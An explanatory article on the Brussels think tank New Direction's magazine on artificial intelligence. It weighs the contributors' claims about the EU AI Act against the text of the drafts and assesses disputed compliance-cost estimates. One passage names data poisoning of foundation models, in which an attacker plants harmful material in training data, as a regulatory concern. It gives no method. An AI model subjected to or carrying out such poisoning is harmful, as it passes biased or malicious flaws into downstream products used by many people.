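# New Direction's publications on artificial intelligence and the EU AI Act

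## The foundation, its AI magazine and the law under debate

New Direction – Foundation for European Reform is a conservative, free-market think tank in Brussels. It is the political foundation of the European Conservatives and Reformists Party (ECR), an alliance of right-wing national parties. The European Parliament partly funds such foundations, which publish research and hold events. A group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also uses the name ECR. The party, group and foundation are separate, but some politicians hold posts in more than one of them. The foundation's main known publication on artificial intelligence is a magazine from around the turn of 2021 and 2022, when the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on the technology.

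New Direction was founded in 2010, with Margaret Thatcher as its patron. In the programme of a May 2025 conference, however, New Direction (2025) names Thatcher as its founder and 2009 as the founding year. The ECR party and group grew from the Prague Declaration, a statement of principles issued that same year. The foundation is legally a Belgian not-for-profit association. The Parliament pays part of its budget and arranges the audit of its accounts. Grant Thornton produced its *Independent auditor's report on the financial year ended 31 December 2020* (2021) under a service contract with the Parliament.

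Tomasz Poręba, a Polish politician who was an MEP when the magazine came out, led the foundation until January 2025. His successor is Nicola Procaccini, an Italian MEP who also co-chairs the ECR Group. Poręba kept a seat on the board. One of Procaccini's two vice-presidents is Roberts Zīle, a Latvian MEP who wrote for the magazine. In the 2025 programme, New Direction disclaims responsibility for the opinions in its publications and leaves liability with each author. This disclaimer is later than the magazine but fits it well, since the contributors disagree about regulation.

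### The AI Act from draft to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft tied a firm's duties to the use of an AI system and the harm which that use could do, and the final law keeps this design. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices. One is social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
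- **High risk.** Software that sorts CVs for recruiters belongs here, as does credit scoring that can cost someone a loan. Such systems may go on the market, but they bring duties on documentation, data, human oversight and testing. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system and sells it, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.
- **Limited risk.** A customer-service chatbot is the usual example. People must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine.
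- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other everyday software fall into this level, and the Act adds no specific requirements for them.

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses and be built into other firms' products. Writers at the time often called them foundation models. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added duties for providers of these models. The magazine therefore discusses a different text from the one that became law.

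The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and it entered into force that August, with its parts taking effect in stages. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, the bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay and simplify parts of the Act. Its main effect, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), would be to give firms using AI to analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loans more than a year longer to prepare.

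Parliament and Council adopted the amending law in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to FPF (2026). The costly high-risk duties that worried the magazine's critics do not yet apply to anyone. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. FPF lists late technical standards and missing guidance among the reasons for the delay. The amending law kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 and set 2 December 2026 as the start date for a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

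### The magazine

New Direction's *Artificial Intelligence* is an 88-page special issue with sixteen articles. It is separate from the foundation's flagship annual on politics and culture, whose third edition, *The European Journal #3*, also appeared in the pandemic years.

The special issue carries no publication date. Its file name points to 2021, but the articles suggest that it came out a little later. Zīle cites a European Parliament document of 21 December 2021 and dates a *Financial Times* article of March 2021 to "a year ago". Pieter Cleppe, a Brussels journalist, refers to 2017 as five years ago. But Elmārs Kehris, a Latvian economist, dates the Commission's proposal to "earlier in 2021". The contributors probably wrote during 2021, and the foundation probably released the issue in the first months of 2022, well before ChatGPT launched that November.

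In his foreword, Poręba divides the articles into two broad categories. One covers AI's opportunities and limitations in various industries and the economy at large. The other covers the EU, which he thinks is falling behind other advanced economies, and what the Union and its member states should do about it. He does not say which category each article belongs to, and several on jobs and skills would fit either.

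| Author | Affiliation at the time | Subject | Earlier publication, if stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elisabeth Braw | American Enterprise Institute | Global AI standards and competition with China | None stated |
| Francisco L. Rivera-Batiz | Columbia University | AI and the world economy | None stated |
| Tomasz Poręba | MEP; president of New Direction | AI in cars | None stated |
| Mia Hoffmann and Laura Nurski | Bruegel | Europe's shortages of skills, data and finance | Bruegel, December 2021 |
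| Roberts Zīle | MEP | The EU's approach to AI | None stated |
| Thomas Bolander | Technical University of Denmark | The need for better algorithms | None stated |
| Annelore Verhagen | OECD | AI in adult training | OECD working paper |
| Konstantinos Pouliakas | Cedefop | AI and workers' skills | None stated |
| Jeisson Cardenas Rubio and Chris Warhurst | University of Warwick | Labour market data from online job adverts | None stated |
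| Daron Acemoglu | MIT | AI's effect on jobs | Toulouse Network for Information Technology |
| Elmārs Kehris | Riga Technical University (PhD candidate) | The EU's approach to AI | None stated |
| Pieter Cleppe | Brussels Report | The draft AI Act | None stated |
| Dace Melbārde | MEP; vice-chair of the culture and education committee | AI in schools | None stated |
| Mia Hoffmann and Laura Nurski | Bruegel | Workers' acceptance of AI | Bruegel, June 2021 |
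| Elise Pinto | Vocads | Voice technology | None stated |
| Vida Groznik | NEUS Diagnostics; University of Primorska | AI in medicine | None stated |

Four of the sixteen pieces are reprints or adaptations of work for other institutions. Two come from Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, and one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. Acemoglu wrote the fourth for a research network that Microsoft funds. The other twelve carry no note of reprinting or adaptation, which suggests but does not prove that the foundation commissioned them.

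Three of the authors, Poręba, Zīle and Melbārde, were sitting politicians. Braw and Cleppe are commentators, and Pinto and Groznik ran companies that sell AI products. Researchers wrote the remaining nine articles, and they include a doctoral student and Acemoglu, one of the most cited economists in the world. The reprints add academic weight to the issue, but none is about the AI Act.

### Work, schools and medicine

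Seven of the articles have little or nothing to do with the draft law. Of these, Rivera-Batiz's has the widest subject. He writes that most economists have studied AI as further automation, in which machines take over tasks from workers, but he expects it to have a larger effect through invention. His main example is halicin, an antibiotic that a team led by MIT researchers found by training a neural network to recognise molecules that stop the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. If AI speeds up discovery in this way across many industries, it could revive the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. He supports this with examples but does not estimate the size of the gain himself.

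The second half of Rivera-Batiz's article does not fit easily with the foundation's free-market outlook. He expects the profits to go to a few rich countries and a few dominant firms, and he fears government surveillance and a new arms race. His remedies include treaties on military AI, and public or non-governmental bodies with the power to control unethical uses.

Two articles discuss adult training. Verhagen reports that only four in ten adults in OECD countries take part in education or training in a given year. She says AI could help by letting learners skip what they already know and by matching courses to the skills employers want. But the same tools could shut out the quarter of adults who lack even basic digital skills, as well as small firms, which may lack the data and computing power the tools need. She ends by noting the lack of scientific evidence that AI training tools work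 better than human teachers or ordinary software, and wants more research before governments and employers spend money on expanding their use.

Pouliakas works at Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, and uses its surveys to calm fears of mass unemployment. He estimated in earlier research that about 14% of EU jobs faced a very high risk of automation, while close to four in ten were likely to see marked changes in their tasks. He also separates exposure to AI from the risk of automation, because the routine and manual tasks that machines can take over differ from the tasks common in jobs with high AI exposure, such as creative thinking. He writes that about 8% of EU workers do programming that also involves AI methods, but the survey question covered writing any code, "including using artificial intelligence methods". The 8% is therefore the share who program at all, and the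 share who use AI could be much smaller.

Part of Pouliakas's analysis uses millions of online job adverts, and Cardenas Rubio and Warhurst examine that kind of data in the article that follows his. They explain that official labour surveys are slow and expensive, and that their samples are often too small to show which skills a region lacks. Programs that collect adverts from job websites can provide this detail almost immediately. But employers post the same vacancy on several sites, and recruitment agencies sometimes advertise jobs that do not exist in order to collect CVs. Low-skilled jobs are often filled by word of mouth and never appear online, and in Colombia, farming is largely absent from the data. These gaps weaken any conclusion drawn from the adverts about the whole workforce, including conclusions about AI.

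Melbārde wants schools to use AI for marking, lesson planning and exercises suited to each pupil. According to a study she cites but does not name, full use of automation could save teachers 13 hours a week. Her longest example is Estonia, whose schools coped well with the closures of 2020 because they had built up online teaching since the 1990s. This is good evidence for early investment in digital schooling but offers little evidence about AI, which she hardly mentions in her account of Estonia.

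The two company heads write about their own markets. Pinto argues that voice assistants will bring elderly and disabled people online and raise sales for web shops, and she names her firm, Vocads, as a supplier of the technology. Groznik's survey of medicine is better supported by published research. She describes treatments fitted to the individual patient, "digital twins" (computer models of a patient's body on which doctors could test a therapy) and the search for new drugs, where each successful drug costs more than $1.3 billion on average. Her company, NEUS Diagnostics, records people's eye movements while they read and uses AI to detect early cognitive decline. Some of the papers she cites for this method are her own.

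### Who attacks the AI Act

Only three of the sixteen articles, those by Zīle, Kehris and Cleppe, discuss the draft AI Act. All three are hostile to it, and only Cleppe discusses the gap on general-purpose models. Poręba complains in his article on cars that the EU focuses too much on regulation and too little on funding, but he does not mention the Act.

Other contributors want rules. Braw would like the EU to draft global standards for AI and invite other countries to sign up. Bolander, a computer scientist, calls the EU's aim of leading in trustworthy AI noble and expects those who achieve it to win in the long run. Hoffmann and Nurski list regulation as one thing that would help workers trust the technology. Because the contributors disagree, the magazine cannot be taken as New Direction's verdict on the law, let alone the ECR Party's.

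The critics have ties to one another and to the foundation. Zīle and Kehris both appeal to the same position paper, in which fourteen member states asked for a light touch before the Commission published its draft. New Direction's 2025 programme lists Kehris as a speaker for the Latvian Economists Association, a free-market think tank that Zīle co-founded. The listing dates from about three years after the magazine and does not show that the two men worked together when the magazine appeared, but it is a reason not to count their articles as two independent assessments.

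## Arguments from the text of the draft law: risk categories and general-purpose AI

Kehris, Zīle and Cleppe all make claims about the draft AI Act that readers can check against its wording. The relevant versions are the Commission's 2021 proposal and a partial redraft of 29 November 2021 by Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council and so led the talks among the governments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) prints the Slovenian changes within the Commission's text. The redraft mainly covers the scope, the definitions, the bans and the high-risk list. The presidency left most of the detailed duties for high-risk systems as the Commission had written them because it lacked time to revise them.

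### Sorting AI by risk

None of the three critics completely rejects sorting AI by risk. In New Direction's magazine, Kehris calls it "a reasonable approach". He objects to what he sees as an overall emphasis on preventing any possible risk, but cites no provision that shows it. Later in the article, he describes the risks of AI as "limited and mostly unfounded" and expects companies to deal with them in time. This is hard to reconcile with calling the approach reasonable, because there is little reason to sort systems by risk if the risks are mostly unfounded. Kehris also warns that rapid technological change could leave low-skilled people segregated, which is more than a limited risk, although the AI Act was never meant to deal with it.

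Zīle makes a similar complaint about what he calls "zero risk bias", a tendency to eliminate any risk regardless of the downsides. His evidence is that most of the nearly 1,400 amendments to a report by the Parliament's special committee on AI dealt with risks and not opportunities. He does not explain how he counted them. The report was also separate from the AI Act and had no legal force, so the amendments are evidence of the mood among MEPs rather than of the draft's content. Zīle lists the draft's risk levels as limited, high and unacceptable. He omits minimal risk, the level for most everyday software, which makes the draft look broader than it was.

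The draft law allowed some risk, contrary to the charge that it demanded zero risk. Article 9 of the 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as possible through design, but it let them sell a system whose remaining risk was "judged acceptable". Providers did not have to test a system beyond what its purpose required. The preamble limited the high-risk category to systems with a significant harmful impact on health, safety or fundamental rights.

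One provision of the draft, Article 10, does fit the complaint. It required the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any large data set meets. Neither Kehris nor Zīle mentions this requirement, though it is better evidence of an excessive demand than anything they offer. The final Act requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". A provider can also show that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

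Cleppe goes through the draft in more detail than the other two. He correctly reports that Slovenia wanted to extend the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private firms and to take crime analytics off the high-risk list. His example of a high-risk use is insurance pricing, which Slovenia had just added to the list. The final Act keeps it there only for life and health insurance.

Cleppe's account of biometric identification is less reliable. He writes that the draft would restrict such systems to law enforcement and its collaborators. But Article 5 would have banned the police, and anyone acting for them, from using these systems to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions such as the search for missing children or the prevention of a terrorist attack. To use an exception, they would normally have needed prior permission from a judge or an independent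 authority. The ban did not cover other users, such as shops. They would have faced the high-risk rules, as well as EU data protection law, which already prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

### The claim about bank loans

Slovenia wanted to widen the ban on social scoring and to extend the ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to cover a person's "social or economic situation". Cleppe writes that this means banks could not use "such arrangements" to assess whether borrowers will repay their loans.

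The Slovenian draft did not ban credit scoring. Its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applied only to systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and estimating whether someone will repay a loan does not do that. Its ban on social scoring applied where a score led to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Slovenia added a line to the preamble to protect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose. The draft also listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, and Article 19 let banks have their credit-scoring software assessed as part of their normal supervision, which would be unnecessary if the software were illegal.

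The final Act also lets banks use AI to judge whether borrowers will repay, provided that they and their suppliers meet the high-risk duties once these apply. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud, and its preamble still protects lawful evaluations. Cleppe's sentence is closer to the truth if "such arrangements" means only the banned kind of social scoring. A bank could break the law by refusing loans because of applicants' behaviour in an unrelated part of life, but this is a much smaller restriction than a ban on using AI to predict repayment.

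### Contributors who see an advantage in rules

Braw starts from the lack of international rules. Companies develop their own technical standards and hope that others will adopt them, and the Chinese government is pushing to make its firms' standards the default. She suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, might police the global standards she wants the EU to draft. If enough other countries signed up, China might join to avoid losing business. She does not mention the Commission's proposal, which was already public, or take a position on its risk levels.

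Braw's main reason for thinking that others would follow is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which she credits with making the Union a "regulatory superpower". Zīle and Cleppe treat the same law as a warning, and both quote Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped to shape it and later complained that it was out of date and held back new technology. The two views are compatible, since a law can spread abroad and still do damage at home. Braw also wants the EU to encourage its companies and researchers to innovate as fast as their Chinese rivals. Unlike the critics, she believes the EU can gain influence by writing rules before it has caught up in the technology. Zīle fears that the EU will end up with "gold standard" legislation and no AI of its own.

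Bolander concedes that rules against "bad AI" may at first look like an obstacle to business. But he thinks trustworthy AI will win out because it is "bound to become the global norm". He offers little support for this beyond saying that many colleagues outside Europe admire how seriously the EU takes ethics.

Bolander's technical argument is more useful for judging the draft. In its 2020 white paper, which preceded the proposal, the Commission called for AI systems to be trained on data broad enough to cover every scenario needed to avoid danger. Bolander doubts that data alone can achieve this and calls for algorithms that can cope with unfamiliar situations. If he is right, a firm could satisfy the data rules in Article 10 and still sell an unsafe system. The proposal also had general requirements on accuracy and robustness, so it did not rely on data alone. Still, his objection concerns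 whether the requirements would make AI safer, which Kehris and Zīle do not discuss.

### Cleppe's argument about general-purpose AI

According to the headline of Cleppe's article, the Act will "fail to prevent the real risks". By real risks he means flaws in foundation models that pass into everything built on them. His examples are bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful material in a model's training data. He argues that the draft had loopholes that would let these flaws through.

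He takes this argument from Science|Business' *New type of powerful artificial intelligence could make EU's new law obsolete*, chiefly from its interview with Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on dangers from new technologies. The article also reports that Stanford researchers had GPT-3, a language model by the American company OpenAI, complete a joke that began with two Muslims walking into a place. Two-thirds of the completions were violent, a far higher share than for Christians, Sikhs or Jews. A firm that built a teaching aid or a chatbot on such a model could unknowingly bring the same bias into its product.

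Brown's argument has four steps:

1. The draft attached duties to an AI system's intended purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring.
2. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer could stay outside the law.
3. The duties would then fall on the firms that turn the model into a product for a particular use.
4. The developers are mostly large American and Chinese companies, while many of the firms building on their models are European start-ups and SMEs, so the rules could make Europe's technology sector less competitive.

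The second and third steps match the Slovenian text, which excluded general-purpose systems more explicitly than the word "loophole" suggests. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system within the law, and the definitions stated that such systems had no intended purpose. Anyone who sold or used one for a regulated purpose would count as its provider.

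The fourth step is weaker because the duties applied to every firm selling a high-risk system in the EU, wherever it was based. An American start-up with a recruitment tool would have had the same obligations as a French one. The duties put firms that build on models at a disadvantage to firms that develop them, which puts Europe at a disadvantage only to the extent that it has many of the former and few of the latter. That was a reasonable description of the market in 2021, but neither Brown nor Cleppe gives figures for it.

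Cleppe adds his own suggestion that banned practices such as social scoring "may still escape a ban" if they run on a foundation model. Science|Business does not quote Brown as saying this, and the draft does not support it. The exclusion protected the model's developer, but Article 5 still banned the use itself, and Article 52a brought anyone who used a general-purpose model for a regulated purpose back under the law.

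He also leaves out the replies in the article. A Commission spokesman said that the technology underlying a high-risk system would come under strict scrutiny, and that the Commission could update the high-risk list. The second point was only partly true, because Article 7 allowed additions only within the eight areas already on the list. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, shared the concern about foundation models but defended the EU's focus on uses. He argued that weighing the benefits and dangers of a particular self-driving car is much easier than judging a model in the abstract, and that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models. One of Brown's own examples supports Liang's argument. A model that cannot measure its own uncertainty does little harm if used to recommend films, but could be dangerous if used to prescribe drugs.

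Brown's remedy fits poorly with the rest of Cleppe's article. The Future of Life Institute wanted the law to class foundation models as high-risk from the start, whatever their use. Cleppe mentions that Brown wanted rules on a system's general qualities, such as bias, but does not mention this stronger demand. The institute kept to its view in later negotiations and, in *Protect the EU AI Act*, called an exemption for foundation models "a dangerous misstep".

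Cleppe, by contrast, blames the EU's approach on fear of technology. He wants member states to list the regulatory hurdles for digital businesses and scrap them one by one, ideally by recognising each other's rules. That might help a start-up to sell across borders, but it would do nothing about a biased model. The two positions are compatible only if they are narrowed to the claim that, if the EU must regulate, it should put the duties on the large firms that can correct a model's flaws and spare the small ones that cannot. Cleppe does not argue this. Near the end he writes that it is "better to reserve judgement for now", which is much more cautious than his headline.

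### A recruitment tool under three versions of the law

Suppose a European start-up builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It uses a language model from a large American developer and sells the tool to employers under its own name. Recruitment was a high-risk use in all three versions of the law.

| | 2021 proposal | Slovenian draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | No high-risk duties unless it offers the model for such a use | Expressly outside the law unless it offers the model for a regulated use | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content; further duties for the most powerful models |
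| **Start-up** | All the duties of a high-risk provider | The same | The same, with a legal claim to information from the developer |
| **Employer** | Follow the instructions, use suitable data, monitor the tool and keep its logs | The same | Also assign competent people to oversee the tool, and inform workers and applicants |

The start-up's position hardly changes from one version to the next. In each, it must manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and test the tool's accuracy and security. It may assess the tool itself but must register it in an EU database. The 2021 proposal had already placed these duties on the start-up, so the Slovenian draft did not move them there from the developer. Brown's complaint about a shift makes sense only if the draft is compared with a law that regulates the models themselves.

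The start-up's main difficulty under both drafts was a lack of information. It had to describe any pre-trained system in its product and examine the training data for bias, but only the developer knew what data the model had been trained on. The preamble called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate", but a preamble creates no enforceable duty.

The final Act fills much of this gap. Article 53 requires the developer to tell firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, and Article 25 requires the start-up and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

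This partly meets what Brown wanted, but the Act does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. The developer of an ordinary model must document it but does not have to show that it is free of bias. If the recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the start-up still has to find and correct the fault.

If the start-up retrains the model on past hiring decisions, it may also become a model provider. In that case, the Act's preamble, as quoted in LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down*, limits the start-up's duties to the modification. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of the start-up's product, the employer itself can become the provider of a high-risk system. The Slovenian draft had a similar rule.

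### From the wording of a draft to the effects of a law

A close reading of the Slovenian draft was enough to establish who would have which duties and to identify requirements no firm could meet, such as perfect data. But the text alone could not show how many start-ups would give up a product, or whether they could get the information they needed from a developer by contract. That depends on the market and on the technical standards firms can follow to show that they comply, which did not exist in 2021.

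Cleppe's description of the Slovenian exclusion was broadly correct, but the draft was still being negotiated, and within about six months the exclusion was no longer the Council presidency's position. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that in May 2022 France proposed deleting it and bringing general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses into the law. According to a Council of the EU note from the final negotiations in 2023, the rules that Parliament and the Council later added were meant to share responsibilities more fairly between model developers and the firms that build on their models.

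## Arguments from numbers: compliance costs for small firms and Europe's investment gap

Zīle gives the only forecast in New Direction's magazine of the AI Act's cost. He writes that, according to "one study", the law would cost the European economy over €30 billion in five years and reduce investment by 20%. He adds that small firms would face "prohibitively high" costs if they used a high-risk system. Kehris expects the costs to hit start-ups and SMEs hardest but gives no figure.

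Zīle's source is a July 2021 study by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In the think tank's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He based this estimate on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had requested while preparing the law.

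### How the €31 billion came about

Andrea Renda led the research at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with two consultancies as partners. The team imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the work needed to meet five requirements, which covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Staff would spend about 343 hours on this work, costing €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security tests and data raised the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

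Renda and colleagues estimated the cost for the whole economy by dividing forecasts of AI spending in the EU by €170,000 and multiplying the resulting number of systems by the cost of each. In their high-growth scenario, spending rises by about 44% a year and totals €182 billion between 2021 and 2025. Seventeen per cent of that is roughly €31 billion, which is Mueller's total.

The study's authors worked back to the same sum in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) and called the result grossly exaggerated. It charges the full cost to every AI system, although the main duties applied only to high-risk ones. It also assumes that firms do none of the required work already, when many would test a product's accuracy without any law. Adding up the study's yearly figures shows how much each assumption matters:

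| Assumptions | Cost to the EU economy, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no deduction for existing practice, high market growth | €31.3 billion |
| The same, with low market growth | €13.6 billion |
| All AI systems, existing practice deducted, high market growth | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, existing practice deducted, high market growth | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus an outside assessment of every high-risk system | €4.4 billion |

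The total cost depends most on the share of AI systems that are high-risk, and nobody knew what that share would be. Renda's team assumed 10%, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. Mueller acknowledged in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on this share. He counted about 35% of the economy as high-risk by adding up whole sectors, such as education and health. But the draft covered particular uses within a sector, as CEPS pointed out. In education, it covered software that assesses students or decides who gets a place. Even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the five-year cost would be about €11 billion before any deduction for existing practice. The €31 billion figure would require all AI systems to be high-risk, which Mueller does not claim.

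He had a better argument by December 2021. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) objected that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. That definition could have covered more systems, but only programs with a high-risk use would have faced the expensive duties. The final Act defines AI more narrowly.

The lower estimates have weaknesses too. Renda's team had no data on how much of the work firms already did, so they ranked industries by how intensively they use data and assumed that the best prepared, the IT industry, would save half the cost. Most experts at a workshop they held thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Intellera (2022), which modelled costs for smaller AI providers, also questioned scaling costs in proportion to the whole market and treating providers and users alike. The €2.4 billion estimate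 is more credible than the €31 billion one because it covers roughly the right systems, but it is still a guess about a market and a law that did not yet exist.

The predicted 20% fall in investment is harder to defend. The closest figure in the underlying study is the 17% compliance cost, but a higher cost does not imply an equal fall in investment. Some firms would pay it, while others would move their money into AI outside the high-risk category. If only a tenth of systems bore the cost, it would add less than 2% to total AI spending.

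Zīle finished his article no earlier than late December 2021, about three months after CEPS published its reply, which he does not mention. The forecast period has since ended. Because the high-risk duties will not start until December 2027, the costs cannot have arisen on the schedule Mueller assumed, although some firms have spent money preparing.

The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Cleppe's main comparison of the EU with the United States and China, by Daniel Castro, comes from the same organisation, so the two articles do not rely on independent sources. Haataja and Bryson, who criticised both the Commission's cost analysis and Mueller's, describe the Center as "a high-profile US lobbyist". The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’ from US* (2021) questioned its independence,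 pointing to the think tank's board. Neither Mueller's press release nor the summary in ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) names a funder. The study's main error, however, is in its arithmetic.

### The cost to one small firm

Mueller also calculated that compliance for one high-risk product could cost a small firm up to €400,000, and this figure has a firmer basis. It goes back to an interview Renda's team held with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device and has no quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost at between €264,400 and €401,450, including outside audits and a full-time employee to maintain the system. CEPS later suggested that Mueller had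 probably reached €400,000 by adding two of its figures together, but the total appears in the study itself.

Mueller wrongly presented this as the cost to a typical small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. Only providers needed a quality management system, not firms that merely bought the software. Zīle repeats the mistake when he writes of SMEs that "employ" such a system. For firms that only use such a system, the main cost in the study is human oversight, at about €7,800 a year.

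Mueller adds that €400,000 would consume about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. The 40% figure implies a yearly profit of €1 million and is based on comparing mostly one-off costs with a single year's profit. In later years the firm would pay €71,400, or about 7% of the same profit.

The European Commission's impact assessment, a separate document from the study, gives far lower figures. It puts the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body has to check it. The Commission left out the cost of human oversight because the user pays it, but this explains only part of the difference from the study's €29,277.

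It also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system. Commission staff defended this in the article ITIF carries, saying that most companies making AI systems already had one. In Tech Monitor, a critic of Mueller's estimate likewise called a firm that has to start from scratch a "truly exceptional case". That is plausible for makers of medical devices, which already have to pass safety checks, but less so for a young software company.

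Suppose the start-up with the recruitment tool has 50 employees and one system worth €170,000. It could assess the tool itself instead of paying for outside audits, but the draft still required it to have a quality management system.

| Assumptions | Meeting the requirements | Quality management and assessment | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller's upper figure | Not counted separately | Up to €400,000 | Up to €400,000 |
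| Renda and colleagues, new quality system, outside assessment | €29,000 | €216,000–319,000 | €245,000–348,000 |
| The same, with self-assessment | €29,000 | €156,000–231,000 | €185,000–260,000 |
| Existing quality system, self-assessment | €29,000 | €37,000–52,000 | €66,000–81,000 |
| European Commission, self-assessment | €6,000–7,000 | None | €6,000–7,000 |

The self-assessment rows exclude the study's costs for outside audits and reviews. The row for firms with an existing quality system also excludes the €62,400 salary of the person who maintains it. Renda's team describe this maintenance as normal practice in such firms but include the salary in their own totals.

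Zīle's phrase "prohibitively high" is therefore defensible for a small provider that has to build a quality system from scratch. The study warns that the upfront cost could keep SMEs out of the market, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. The Commission also conceded that its support measures would not fully offset the costs. The phrase is too strong for a provider that already has a quality system, and wrong for a firm that only uses the software. Kehris is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but foreign sellers would have had the same duties.

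Such calculations can show which duties are expensive, but not how many firms will give up a product, which depends on what customers will pay and what competitors do. The calculations also leave out any benefits. The Commission expected the rules to increase trust in AI and therefore demand for it, but did not quantify the effect. It accepted that some products might disappear, such as recruitment software that is profitable only if its provider does not have to stop it discriminating against women. An estimate in euros cannot settle whether that loss is acceptable.

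### Comparisons with the United States and China

The critics in New Direction's magazine also argue that Europe should avoid strict rules because it is already behind. Zīle takes his main figures from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly data report. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from less than $5 billion in 2015 to more than $23.5 billion in 2020, when the EU total was $2 billion. In 2021, the research firm CB Insights listed the hundred most promising AI start-ups, and only six came from the EU.

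A twelvefold difference is too large to dismiss as a quirk of measurement, but it existed before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the Act cannot have caused it. The GDPR, which had applied since 2018, might have contributed, as Cleppe suspects, but totals for whole economies don't show how much was due to the GDPR and how much to Europe's smaller venture capital market or the barriers between its national markets. Zīle himself mentions these barriers and wants the EU to complete its single market for digital services and capital.

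His comparison of public spending is less balanced. He compares €1 billion a year from two EU programmes with about $6 billion of US federal spending in 2021. He acknowledges that member states have their own AI budgets but does not include them in the European figure.

Kehris cites the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, for the claim that Europe needs to invest another €10 billion a year in AI and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, to stay competitive. The Act was likely to cost much less. In the study's high-growth scenario, compliance and outside assessment of high-risk systems together cost €1.5 billion in 2025, so scrapping the duties would not have come close to filling the gap.

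Castro's comparison, which Cleppe uses, covers 30 measures of talent, research, business development and hardware. The United States leads overall and has kept or widened its lead over the EU on nearly three-quarters of the updated measures. Cleppe also writes that China has 500 supercomputers, against 113 in the United States and 91 in the EU. The figure for China probably comes from a misreading of the Top500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest machines that includes those in the United States and the EU.

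Country rankings can also change with the measure. Braw reports that China had the largest share of the world's AI research papers in 2017, but by her figures for 2018, the United States and the EU were far ahead of China in papers per million AI workers. Neither measure shows how much companies use the research, which matters more for Zīle's and Kehris's argument about growth.

### Bruegel's explanation

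Hoffmann and Nurski of Bruegel try to explain the gap and do not list regulation among its causes. They divide progress in AI into research, product development and adoption by ordinary firms, and look for shortages of skills, data and finance at each stage. Europe has many academic researchers, but its leading AI companies employ on average less than half as many researchers as American ones. European venture capital for AI start-ups in 2020 was less than a tenth of the American level and less than a quarter of the Chinese. Europe also generates less data because, they argue, its businesses and public administration have been slow to digitise.

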